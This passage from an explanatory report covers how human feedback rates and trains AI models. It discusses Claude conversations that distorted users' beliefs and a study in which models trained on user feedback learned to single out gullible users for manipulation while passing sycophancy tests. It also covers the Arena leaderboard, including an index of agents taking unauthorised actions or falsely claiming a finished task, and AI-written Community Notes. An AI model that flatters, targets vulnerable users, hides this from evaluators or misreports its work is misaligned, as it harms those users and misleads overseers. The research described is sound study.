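| Distorted value judgements | A user relies on Claude to decide what is right and wrong | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | A user hands many personal decisions over to Claude | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each risk. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with under 1% of those about software.

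These figures are counts of conversations that could mislead someone, not of people who were harmed. Claude models classified the conversations, and over 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. That is a lenient test, because a rating of "moderate" counts as a match for "severe".

The researchers analysed a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each of the three risks, conversations where the risk was moderate or severe received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

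In some conversations, users appeared to have acted on what Claude told them. Some sent a romantic interest a message Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Users who had acted against their values or adopted value judgements that weren't their own gave below-average ratings. But users who had adopted false beliefs, some of whom had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, gave above-average ratings.

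The fall in ratings is weak evidence that people change their minds once they see the consequences, because the researchers didn't ask the same people twice. They identified many of these cases by looking for expressions of regret, and people who express regret tend to give a thumbs-down. Someone who sent Claude's message and was happy with the result may never have mentioned it.

The exception for false beliefs is more informative. If Claude has convinced a man that his colleagues are spying on him, asking him to rate the conversation again a month later won't reveal the error if he still believes it.

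The ratings also call for caution because users choose whether to give them, and most probably don't. One participant in *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of how people respond to chatbots' mistakes, said that explaining why an answer is wrong "is hard". The people who do rate may be unusually pleased or annoyed. The data are also observational, so they can't show how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. Cheng and colleagues' experiments do provide that comparison, because they randomly assigned who got approval. They also found that people rated the riskier answer higher.

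### What a reward model preferred

Developers don't usually train on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a standard reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They created 360 artificial conversations that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to pick the best from larger and larger sets of those answers.

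Suppose 40% of the answers to a prompt are disempowering. A judge that avoids them whenever possible will pick a disempowering answer from a set of four only if all four are disempowering, which happens 0.4⁴ = 2.6% of the time. A judge that ignores this trait will pick one 40% of the time, however large the set. The reward model behaved more like the second judge, since giving it more answers to choose from didn't change the rate much.

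Training against this reward model would therefore probably not make the problem much worse, as training on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might, but it wouldn't fix it either. This result is approximate because the AI grader that labelled the answers was inconsistent. The grader sometimes classed the same advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best".

### Models that learn whom to flatter

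The rarity of severe cases is less reassuring if a company trains directly on users' votes. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small models on feedback from users simulated by language models. In one setting, a chatbot acted as a therapist for users tempted by harmful behaviour such as drug use. Most users rewarded sound advice, but those whose background suggested they were gullible or overdependent rewarded encouragement of the harmful behaviour.

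Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else proper advice. Encouraging everyone would have lost the approval of the other 98%. An average rating would not reveal the harm, because the few users who got bad advice were happy with it.

Chatbots aren't told how gullible real users are, but one that remembers months of conversations may have plenty of clues. Adding safety examples to the training and using an AI judge to filter out harmful conversations both helped in some settings, but in others the models learned subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

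### Heavy use and well-being

Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or any topic they chose.

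People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting levels. But the researchers did not assign how much each person used it. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more because of the breakup. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot, so the slight fall in average loneliness over the month could have been seasonal.

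The random assignment gives better evidence about the effects of design. People with the expressive voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. But OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the expressive voice did not lead to worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text. A feature that increases use is therefore not necessarily harmful, at least at a few minutes a day. The study provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours, because even its heaviest user averaged under half an hour a day.

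Such people may account for much of the emotional use. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a companion study of over 3 million conversations, found that a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the signs of emotional engagement.

### Who can call a rating mistaken

A woman who gives a thumbs-up to a message Claude wrote for her might reasonably ask why a researcher's opinion of it should count for more than her own. In Sharma and colleagues' study, an AI model classified conversations as risky using the researchers' categories. It identified tarot readings as one way Claude could distort beliefs, and many people who enjoy tarot would disagree.

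The researchers take this objection seriously. They argue that people have to discover their own values, and that an AI that replaces a user's values with its own risks disempowering that user, even if the aim is to help. They don't think deference is harmful in itself, since patients sensibly defer to doctors, and they accept that the high ratings may partly reflect a lasting wish to defer.

Users may also have good reasons for liking an agreeable chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) let people choose between response styles. A majority chose the sycophantic AI because it made them feel most understood, not because they thought its advice was better. That is a reasonable basis for choosing, but a developer would be wrong to treat the choice as evidence about the quality of the advice.

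The choice may still have costs that people don't foresee. In a three-week study by the same researchers, users of sycophantic AI became nearly as likely to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family, and they became less satisfied with their real social lives.

The strength of the paternalism objection depends on what the rating is supposed to measure. If a user approves of an answer because it agrees that her neighbours are spying on her, evidence about the neighbours can show that the answer was wrong. If she approves of advice to leave her husband, no outsider can overrule her with the same authority, although she may change her mind later.

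The objection is also much stronger against refusing a request than against leaving a vote out of training. A company that doesn't train on a thumbs-up hasn't overruled the user who gave it, because that user already got the answer. Training on the vote changes the answers other people get, including those who wanted an honest second opinion. But a company that discounts users' votes has to choose another standard, and it has a financial interest in choosing one that keeps people coming back.

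### Asking again later

Asking users again is one way to respect their judgement without relying on their first reaction. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested how ratings change over time. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI model for 5–10 minutes every weekday and rated each conversation on 100-point scales. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to create five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that acted like a friend.

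In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed at any stage. A developer who collected only first impressions would have greatly overestimated how much people valued the friendliness.

Using later ratings would therefore have reduced the reward for friendliness without removing it, while using return visits might have increased it. The friendlier versions left people sadder when conversations ended and more interested in AI companionship in future, but did not measurably improve their emotional or social health. About 23% of all participants became more attached to the AI while liking it less, and this was more common with the friendlier versions. But 45% came to like it more as they became more attached, so attachment alone doesn't show that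 there is a problem.

Participants in this trial rated each new conversation rather than reconsidering old advice. To learn whether advice was good, a company would need to ask users about it after they had acted on it. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. Sharma and colleagues note that the study found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being. Users' willingness to follow advice is therefore not good evidence that it helps them.

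Asking users about regret is more direct, but the question has to match the harm. In a five-day trial of relationship advice with 992 people, Akbulut and colleagues asked whether people regretted sharing personal information with the AI, not whether they regretted taking its advice. They also found that repeated use changed people's views of the AI's competence and usefulness more than personalisation did, so later ratings may partly reflect familiarity with the chatbot.

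Survey results can also be skewed if users who regret the advice reply at a different rate from those who don't. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users regret following some advice. If 30% of them reply to a survey but only 10% of the others do, the company gets 30 replies expressing regret and 90 that don't, and would conclude that 25% of users regret the advice when the true figure is 10%. Paying a random sample to respond would reduce this error. Regret also depends on luck, since a user may regret making an honest apology that was badly received even if the advice to apologize was good.

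None of these studies trained a model on delayed ratings or regret, so we don't know how well either would work as a reward. A model trained this way could still learn to convince people that its advice had worked. The high ratings from Claude users who had adopted false beliefs suggest this is a real risk.

### Asking someone else

Informed third parties can help where users can't see the problem. The Reddit community and the crowdworkers in Cheng and colleagues' study had nothing to gain from pleasing the person who asked. But they heard only one side of the quarrel, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the Reddit verdicts may reflect the norms of one population.

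Third parties may also disagree more than it seems. To check their set of harmful actions, Cheng and colleagues had two trained students judge whether each of 388 statements described something potentially harmful. The students agreed 85% of the time, but one answered yes for 85% of the statements and the other for 97%. At those rates, they would agree 83% of the time by chance, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.12. Both students thought most of the statements described potential harm, but they hardly agreed on which ones didn't.

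Third parties may judge answers better if they are asked a narrower question, such as whether an answer to someone in a conflict considers the other person. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic answers were less likely to mention that person or consider their point of view. A third party can check for this without deciding who was right or telling the user what to value.

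## How Arena ranks AI models by public vote

Arena is a website that ranks AI models by asking visitors which of two answers they prefer. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched it in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena. They later renamed it LMArena and then Arena, and turned it into a company in 2025. Its voters judge answers to their own questions, as ChatGPT's users do when they click thumbs up or down, so they can be just as easily pleased by a wrong answer. But Arena compares models from rival companies and publishes the results. Developers and journalists follow these closely, so every company on the list has a reason to train its models to win votes.

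### From votes to ratings

When a visitor asks Arena a question, such as how to get red wine out of a wool carpet, the site sends it to two models and shows their answers side by side without names. The visitor votes for one or declares a tie, and only then learns which models wrote them. Hiding the names keeps brand loyalty out of the vote, and because visitors bring their own questions, developers can't simply train a model on a fixed list of answers.

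Counting wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. To correct for this, Arena first used Elo ratings, which chess federations update after every game because players improve or decline. In December 2023, as LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains, it switched to the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula OpenAI used to train InstructGPT's reward model. This method fits all the votes at once. Arena kept the chess scale, on which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning.

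| Rating gap | Chance that the higher-rated model wins a vote |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

A 60–40 split between voters corresponds to a gap of about 70 points. A model can therefore rank several places above another and still lose nearly half of their contests. The ratings are also estimates, and models with fewer votes have wider confidence intervals. In an example published with *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's ranking code, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has a rating of 1124 with a 95% confidence interval from about 1118 to 1131.

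### Private tests before Llama 4

Companies can also test unreleased models on Arena under code names. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of two million contests involving 243 models. To find out who was testing privately, they collected contests from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and 10 from Google. The start-up Reka had one, and academic labs had none.

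A company saw each variant's private score and could choose which one to release. The public leaderboard never showed the unreleased variants. Models sometimes misidentify their makers, so the counts are approximate. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on Arena and competes with the companies they criticised.

The researchers called this an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies. Arena replied that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models that year. It said larger labs submitted more because they built more. But Arena promised that a future policy would explicitly state that companies could test several variants, which suggests the existing one hadn't made this clear.

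### The best of 27

Suppose that 27 variants are equally good. Their scores will still differ, because each one meets different voters and questions. The typical size of this chance variation is called the standard error, and the highest of 27 scores will on average be 2.0 standard errors above the true level. If a model faces well-matched opponents whose ratings are already known, then:

standard error ≈ (400 / ln 10) × 2 / √votes ≈ 347 / √votes

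This gives 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. The table shows the average gain a company would get from luck alone by publishing only its best score.

| Equally good variants tested | Gain in standard errors | Gain after 1,000 votes each | Gain after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
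| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

A gain of 13 points raises a model's chance of beating an equal opponent only from 50% to 51.9%, but it can move the model up several places. Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena objected, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. But a company that can choose which score to publish still benefits from that noise, because it can publish the higher score.

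The two sides also disagreed about how large the benefit was. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing and reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one part of their paper, but about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena pointed out that these numbers depended on how much variation the researchers assumed. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes, which would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. The table gives 14 points for the same case, so Arena's estimate seems about right if the gain comes only from luck.

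But real variants differ in quality. When the researchers submitted two versions of another Cohere model, both serious candidates for release, one scored 1097 and the other 1059, with nine models in between. If the true ratings of 27 variants typically differ from their average by 15 points, and each variant gets 3,000 votes, the top scorer will appear about 33 points better than average. About 28 of those points are real, and the other 5 are luck that new votes would remove.

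Arena sees those 28 points as a benefit of testing, since a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. This argument is strong if the winning variant explains things better or makes fewer mistakes, but if the variants differ mainly in tone and layout, the company has mostly learned which style voters like.

### Who gets the questions

A company that runs its own model for Arena also receives the questions that visitors ask it. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Companies receive more questions when they test more variants or their models appear in more contests. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of contests, compared with at most 3.3% for Reka's. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give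 visitors a better experience.

These questions are valuable partly because they recur. Cohere received 7.3% of its December 2024 questions again, word for word, the next month. To measure the advantage of training on Arena data, the researchers trained three copies of a small model with different shares of it. They tested the copies on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's visitors. For ArenaHard, GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Llama 3.1 8B.

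| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena data more than doubled the win rate but didn't improve the exam score. Arena objected that an AI judge had decided the contests, so the experiment didn't measure how people would have voted. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings had a 98.6% correlation with those from Arena's votes, but that correlation might not hold for models trained on this kind of question. The experiment is good evidence that a model learns something specific to Arena's questions from Arena data, but weaker evidence of how far the model would rise on the leaderboard.

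### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues asked for five changes. The table compares them with Arena's current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Request | Current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Arena shares private results only with the company, which can withdraw a variant |
| Limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time | Companies may test several, with no stated limit except Arena's capacity |
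| Retire equal shares of open and closed models | Arena decides which models to retire, without quotas |
| Choose models for contests more fairly | Models usually have an equal chance of selection, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

205 models had nearly stopped appearing in contests, but Arena had officially listed only 47 as retired, which prompted the listing request. Retirement can also make a rating less meaningful, because the mix of questions changes over time. The share of questions in English fell from over 80% in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025, so a model that was retired early was never tested on the newer mix.

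Since July 2025, Arena has given less weight to contests between models that appear often, so frequent appearances shouldn't distort the ratings. But this doesn't help developers who received fewer questions to train on.

Arena also labels an anonymously tested model's score "preliminary" until the model has enough new votes after its release. The new votes correct for lucky scores in testing, but companies can still choose the variant that voters like best.

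Meta entered a version of Llama 4 on Arena that differed from the one people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that it was adding the downloadable version to the site. A company that wants a score to appear on the day of an early release must now confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it can retest it. A company can still tune a model for Arena's voters as long as it releases the same model to everyone.

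### Length, lists and emojis

In 2024, Arena's team wondered why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high, and why Claude ranked lower than people's experience suggested. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang report that adjusting for response length and for formatting such as headings and lists changed the ranking.

Like hired raters, voters may miss factual errors, but they can see at a glance that an answer is long and neatly organised. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Arena doesn't pay anyone to check facts, and a person who asks a question often doesn't know the answer. Surge AI, a data company with a competing business, claims that Arena's voters don't check facts at all, which is surely too sweeping.

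Warmth may help for the same reason, since voters notice a friendly tone more easily than a wrong date. LMArena observed in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* that recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones, and added emoji count and positivity of tone to the features it adjusts for.

The adjustment, called style control, adds terms for style to the Bradley–Terry model. With length as the only feature, it looks like this:

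log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + c × (length of A − length of B)

The software estimates c from all the votes together. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Suppose also that A's answers are longer, and the software estimates that the extra length multiplies the odds of winning by 1.25. The adjusted odds are then 1.5 / 1.25 = 1.2, so A would win about 55% of votes if both models wrote answers of equal length. Its lead shrinks from 70 points to 32.

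The adjustment can correct too much, because longer answers are often better. A longer answer about the carpet might win because it warns that bleach damages wool, and the adjustment would remove some of the credit for that warning. It can also correct too little, because it covers only the features that someone thought to measure. A model that flatters users in plain paragraphs without emojis could keep most of its advantage. Arena acknowledges that its analysis is observational and that a positive tone may be related to the quality of an answer.

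When Arena began turning some ordinary chats into contests in 2026, it found that voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left. This bias is easier to remove than some others because an answer's position on the screen has nothing to do with its quality, so correcting for position takes away no deserved credit.

In November 2025, Arena also introduced a leaderboard based on the most expert-level 5.5% of questions, which it said separated models more sharply. But a person who can ask a difficult question may not be able to tell which answer is right, and adjusting the votes can't correct for errors that voters didn't notice.

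### Manipulated votes

Everything so far assumes that people vote honestly. Singh and colleagues cite several studies that found people could manipulate rankings like Arena's at low cost, because users can sometimes work out which model wrote an anonymous answer and then vote for or against it. When only a few points separate neighbouring models, a small bias in the votes can change their order.

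Arena limits how many votes can come from one internet address and uses software to block bots. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena also discards conversations in which users try to get a model to reveal its identity, which account for less than 4% of votes. Since September 2025 it has removed votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. These measures make manipulation harder, but outsiders can't tell how much still happens. Singh and colleagues couldn't investigate manipulation because Arena had already removed suspicious votes from the data it released.

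### Agents and measures other than votes

By June 2026 Arena had collected 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, according to Sacra, an investment research firm. That month Arena launched a leaderboard for agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, such as building a website or analysing a set of files. Comparing two hour-long coding sessions is much harder than comparing two carpet-cleaning tips, which a user can do in a minute.

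Arena therefore measures what happens during the work, including whether users download an agent's files, express disapproval or ask it to try again. Some of these signals record behaviour rather than judgement, and they have the same weakness as clicks in a social media feed. A download shows that a user wanted a spreadsheet, but it doesn't show whether the totals are correct.

The people who define such measures can also get them wrong. Arena's first measure of "steerability" recorded whether an agent fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it. An agent that made ten mistakes and fixed eight would score 80%, while one that made two and fixed one would score 50%, despite making fewer mistakes and leaving fewer unfixed. Arena noticed that agents were getting no credit for being right the first time, and in September 2026 it changed the measure to count every turn it could judge. In October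 it replaced its measure of how agents handle failed computer commands, and an AI judge now decides what counts as a failure. Arena said many models' scores shifted as a result.

In October Arena also launched an Alignment Index, which measures how often agents take unauthorised actions, misattribute statements or facts, or falsely say they have finished a task. Several OpenAI models ranked near the top of the first version, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Preference votes are poorly suited to finding such failures, because a user who wrongly believes that an agent has finished the job may be happy with it.

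### Customers on the leaderboard

Voting is free, but since September 2025 Arena has sold AI labs and other businesses detailed analyses of models' performance based on its users' feedback. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026 this service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. In October investors put another $200 million into the company at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

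Arena thus earns money from companies whose models it ranks. Its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, calls the public leaderboard a charity and says companies can't pay to get a model on or off it, according to Latent Space's *[State of Evals] LMArena's $1.7B Vision*. The founders argue that Arena has "structural neutrality" because users' votes determine the scores and anyone can inspect the software that processes the votes, according to a summary of Equity's *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry* (2026).

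This is a good answer to the suspicion that Arena sells places on the leaderboard. Arena also can't favour all its customers at once, since one model can only rise if another falls. But Arena's staff, rather than voters, decide how many private variants a company may test, which models appear most often and what Arena adjusts for. They have even more discretion over the agent measures, which they define themselves.

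The more likely danger is that the rules come to suit large AI companies as a group. Arena charges customers by usage, so it has a financial reason to encourage testing. A strict limit on private variants would mostly affect the labs that test the most. The academic labs and small developers that would benefit from a limit probably bring in much less money. This doesn't prove that revenue influenced the policy, and Arena allowed private testing before it had a product to sell.

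Publishing more data would make Arena's neutrality easier to check. In May 2025 LMArena (2025) promised that from July it would share all the votes behind the public leaderboard, so that others could reproduce the rankings. In its current policy, Arena does not repeat that promise and says only that it releases "a fraction of the data". Even with all the public votes, outsiders could not tell how many variants a company had tried before choosing one, because Arena still keeps the scores of those variants private.

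## How Community Notes combines ratings from people who disagree

A model can climb Arena's leaderboard by pleasing a majority of voters, however much the rest dislike its answers. Community Notes, X's crowdsourced fact-checking system, requires more than a majority. Volunteers write short, sourced notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X displays a note under a post only if people who usually disagree with each other give it good ratings. Researchers call this bridging-based ranking.

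Twitter (now X) started the system as Birdwatch in January 2021. Since September 2025, X has also let AI systems write notes, but people still do all the rating.

### How the algorithm scores a note

At first, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful", so a large or well-organised group could get its own notes approved. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the algorithm that Twitter's staff built to replace this rule. It predicts how each rater will rate each note, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

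predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The overall mean reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful, and the rater intercept adjusts it for how generous a particular rater is. The rater's factor and the note's factor represent viewpoint. The predicted rating goes up if the two factors have the same sign and down if their signs differ.

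The algorithm finds the values that best fit all the ratings, without using labels for which raters are on the left or the right. People who tend to like the same notes end up with similar factors. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that in practice the factor aligns closely with politics, with negative values on the left and positive values on the right. The 2022 version had only one factor because adding another hardly improved the predictions.

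The note intercept is the part of a note's rating that neither the raters' generosity nor their viewpoints can explain. X uses it as the note's helpfulness score. Under the 2022 rules, a note appeared if its intercept was at least 0.40.

Suppose the overall mean is 0.2, all raters are equally generous, left-leaning raters have a factor of −1, and right-leaning raters have a factor of +1. Two notes each get ten ratings, eight of them "helpful".

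| | Left-leaning raters | Right-leaning raters | Average rating | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 8 of 8 say helpful | 0 of 2 say helpful | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Note B | 4 of 5 say helpful | 4 of 5 say helpful | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |

For note A, the formula has to give 1 for raters on the left and 0 for raters on the right:

0.2 + 0.3 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1

0.2 + 0.3 + (1 × −0.5) = 0

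Note B appears and note A doesn't, although they would have tied in a simple vote. In this simplified case, the intercept is the average rating a note would have received if both sides had rated it in equal numbers, minus the overall mean. This corrects for differences in how many people from each side rated the note. A note can still appear without approval from most people on both sides. For example, one that everyone on the left and 40% of people on the right found helpful would score 0.5 and appear.

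The algorithm also penalises large values, and the penalty is five times as heavy for intercepts as for factors. In the example this only lowers the scores to 0.29 and 0.59, but the effect is much larger when one side hasn't rated a note. Suppose five left-leaning raters all call a note helpful. An intercept of 0.8 would explain their ratings perfectly, but so would a factor showing that the note appeals strongly to left-leaning raters. Because the penalty on factors is smaller, the algorithm attributes most of their approval to viewpoint and gives the note an intercept of only about 0.13. The note stays hidden, despite its perfect average, until people on the other side rate it too.

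After a first round of scoring, the 2022 version dropped raters whose early ratings matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time, along with people who had written too many unhelpful notes. This removed about half the raters. The filter probably excluded many careless and malicious people, but it also counted against anyone who was right when most others were wrong.

### Tests against a simple vote

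Wojcik and colleagues compared the new method with the 84% rule in a survey of 7,387 Twitter users in December 2021. People who saw a note chosen by the new method were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84% rule, the reduction was 22%. Republicans rated the new method's notes about ten percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Democrats rated them about three points more helpful.

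The 41% reduction is probably an overestimate. The researchers used this survey to choose between several algorithms, and the top scorer in such a comparison tends to have been lucky, as would the top scorer among 27 equally good models on Arena. In a new survey the following April, the reduction was 26%, though that survey also used different notes and a lower threshold for including them. Even then, nearly 80% of Democrats but only about half of Republicans found the chosen notes helpful, so the method had narrowed the gap between the parties but not closed it.

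### Effects on the spread of misleading posts

Notes appear to reduce the spread of the posts they are attached to. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, cite one study that found a 46% drop in reposts after a note appeared and another that found 62% less spread. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) also found fewer views, likes and replies, and the effects were largest when the note came soon after the post.

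The evidence that notes reduce misinformation across the whole platform is weaker. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) points out that one group of researchers first estimated that notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 61% on average, but later found no effect on engagement with misinformation.

Both findings could be right, because most notes come late or not at all. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement has happened, and 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never show one. If reposts follow the same pattern as engagement, a note that prevents 46% of later reposts prevents about 9% of the post's total. Only 9% of posts with proposed notes show one, so if all these posts are equally popular, notes reduce reposts across the group by less than 1%.

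In July 2026 Elon Musk, who owns X, said the platform would message users about posts that receive a note (Campbell, 2026, *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*). These messages could correct some people's beliefs after they have seen a post, but can't undo reposts they have already made.

### Notes without a verdict

In October 2026, 88% of all notes had the status "Needs More Ratings", and that share had barely changed in three years, according to DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*. Some of these notes had plenty of ratings but no agreement, while others had hardly any ratings. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes for X's owner, report that 54% of undecided notes have fewer than the ten ratings a note effectively needs to appear. More raters could help many of those notes appear, but they wouldn't necessarily resolve the disagreements.

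However, the number of volunteers fell worldwide in 2025, even though the number of people writing notes in Japanese grew by 8%. Indicator, a news site that covers online deception, reported an 8.4% drop in the number of people who write at least one note a month.

After adjusting for viewpoint, the algorithm gives someone who carefully checks the sources no more influence over a note's score than someone who guesses. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) argue that this slows consensus, and they propose a version that takes rater quality into account.

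### Letting AI write the notes

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked at X, proposed letting both people and AI systems write notes, to get more notes faster, while only people rate them. They argued that trust in a note depends on who evaluates it rather than who drafts it.

They also proposed training AI writers on the ratings, which they called reinforcement learning from community feedback. While InstructGPT's reward model predicted a single score for each answer regardless of the rater, a reward model for notes would predict how people with different viewpoints would rate a draft. The reward would be the draft's expected note intercept, calculated from those predicted ratings, so an AI writer would gain little by pleasing only one side.

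AI writes a large share of the notes that X displays. At an early stage, eight AI accounts were writing 5–10% of them each day, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Indicator found that eight AI contributors were writing 50.3% by May 2026. In September, six accounts wrote 55%, and DiResta reported that X operated all six. Community Notes was meant partly to stop the company from deciding what counted as misinformation. Volunteers still rate these notes, but X now chooses which posts its own systems write about and what their notes say.

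The AI notes don't seem to have simply replaced human ones. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived. In June 2026, 42% of posts with a displayed note had only AI-written notes. The researchers take this to mean that people were satisfied with the AI notes, but some volunteers may have stopped writing because an AI system usually wrote a note first. Li and colleagues had warned that this could happen.

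### How raters judge AI notes

Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X for three months and used 108,169 ratings to compare its 1,614 notes with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same posts. "Critical ratings" in the table are ratings of not helpful or only somewhat helpful, for which raters could tick reasons.

| Measure | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Notes displayed on X | 13.1% | 18.0% |
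| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Average score from people who rated every note on a post | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Critical ratings that said "argumentative or biased" | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Critical ratings that said "missing or unreliable sources" | 21.8% | 26.5% |
| Critical ratings that said "note not needed" | 36.6% | 25.7% |
| Critical ratings that said "incorrect" | 24.0% | 22.6% |

X displayed fewer of the AI notes, apparently mainly because they came later. AI systems could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, and a late note gets fewer ratings, which lowers its score. But individual raters liked the AI notes better. Raters in the political centre were about ten percentage points more favourable to them than to human notes, and the difference was smaller among raters on the right. When the same person rated both kinds of note on one post, 71% of the comparisons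 were ties, and the rater preferred the AI note in 54% of the rest.

The reasons raters gave suggest that they preferred the AI notes for their tone and sources. They were about equally likely to call the two kinds of note incorrect, and the small difference in the table could easily be due to chance. They were much more likely to call an AI note unnecessary, often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

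Other comparisons depend on which notes they count. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that 18.0% of AI notes were displayed between September 2025 and March 2026, compared with 8.9% of human notes. But X's own writers delete notes that are likely to fail. Counting those deleted notes, DiResta put these writers' success rate at about 9%.

AI writers have not made rating faster. The R Street Institute found that AI and human notes took about the same time to get a verdict, a median of 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 for human ones. Since then, X's AI writers have become quick to propose notes. When they and someone else both write about a post, theirs comes first 60% of the time, but it still has to wait for ratings.

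X ran into the same shortage when it combined human and AI writing. Since February 2026, an AI system has drafted "collaborative notes" and revised them using volunteers' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that the suggestions improved the notes, particularly when they challenged a draft's main claim. But X displayed a smaller share of collaborative notes than of notes written by people alone or by AI alone, and a lack of ratings was a major obstacle. Collaborative notes also tended to cover posts that no one else had written about.

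### Training AI to win approval

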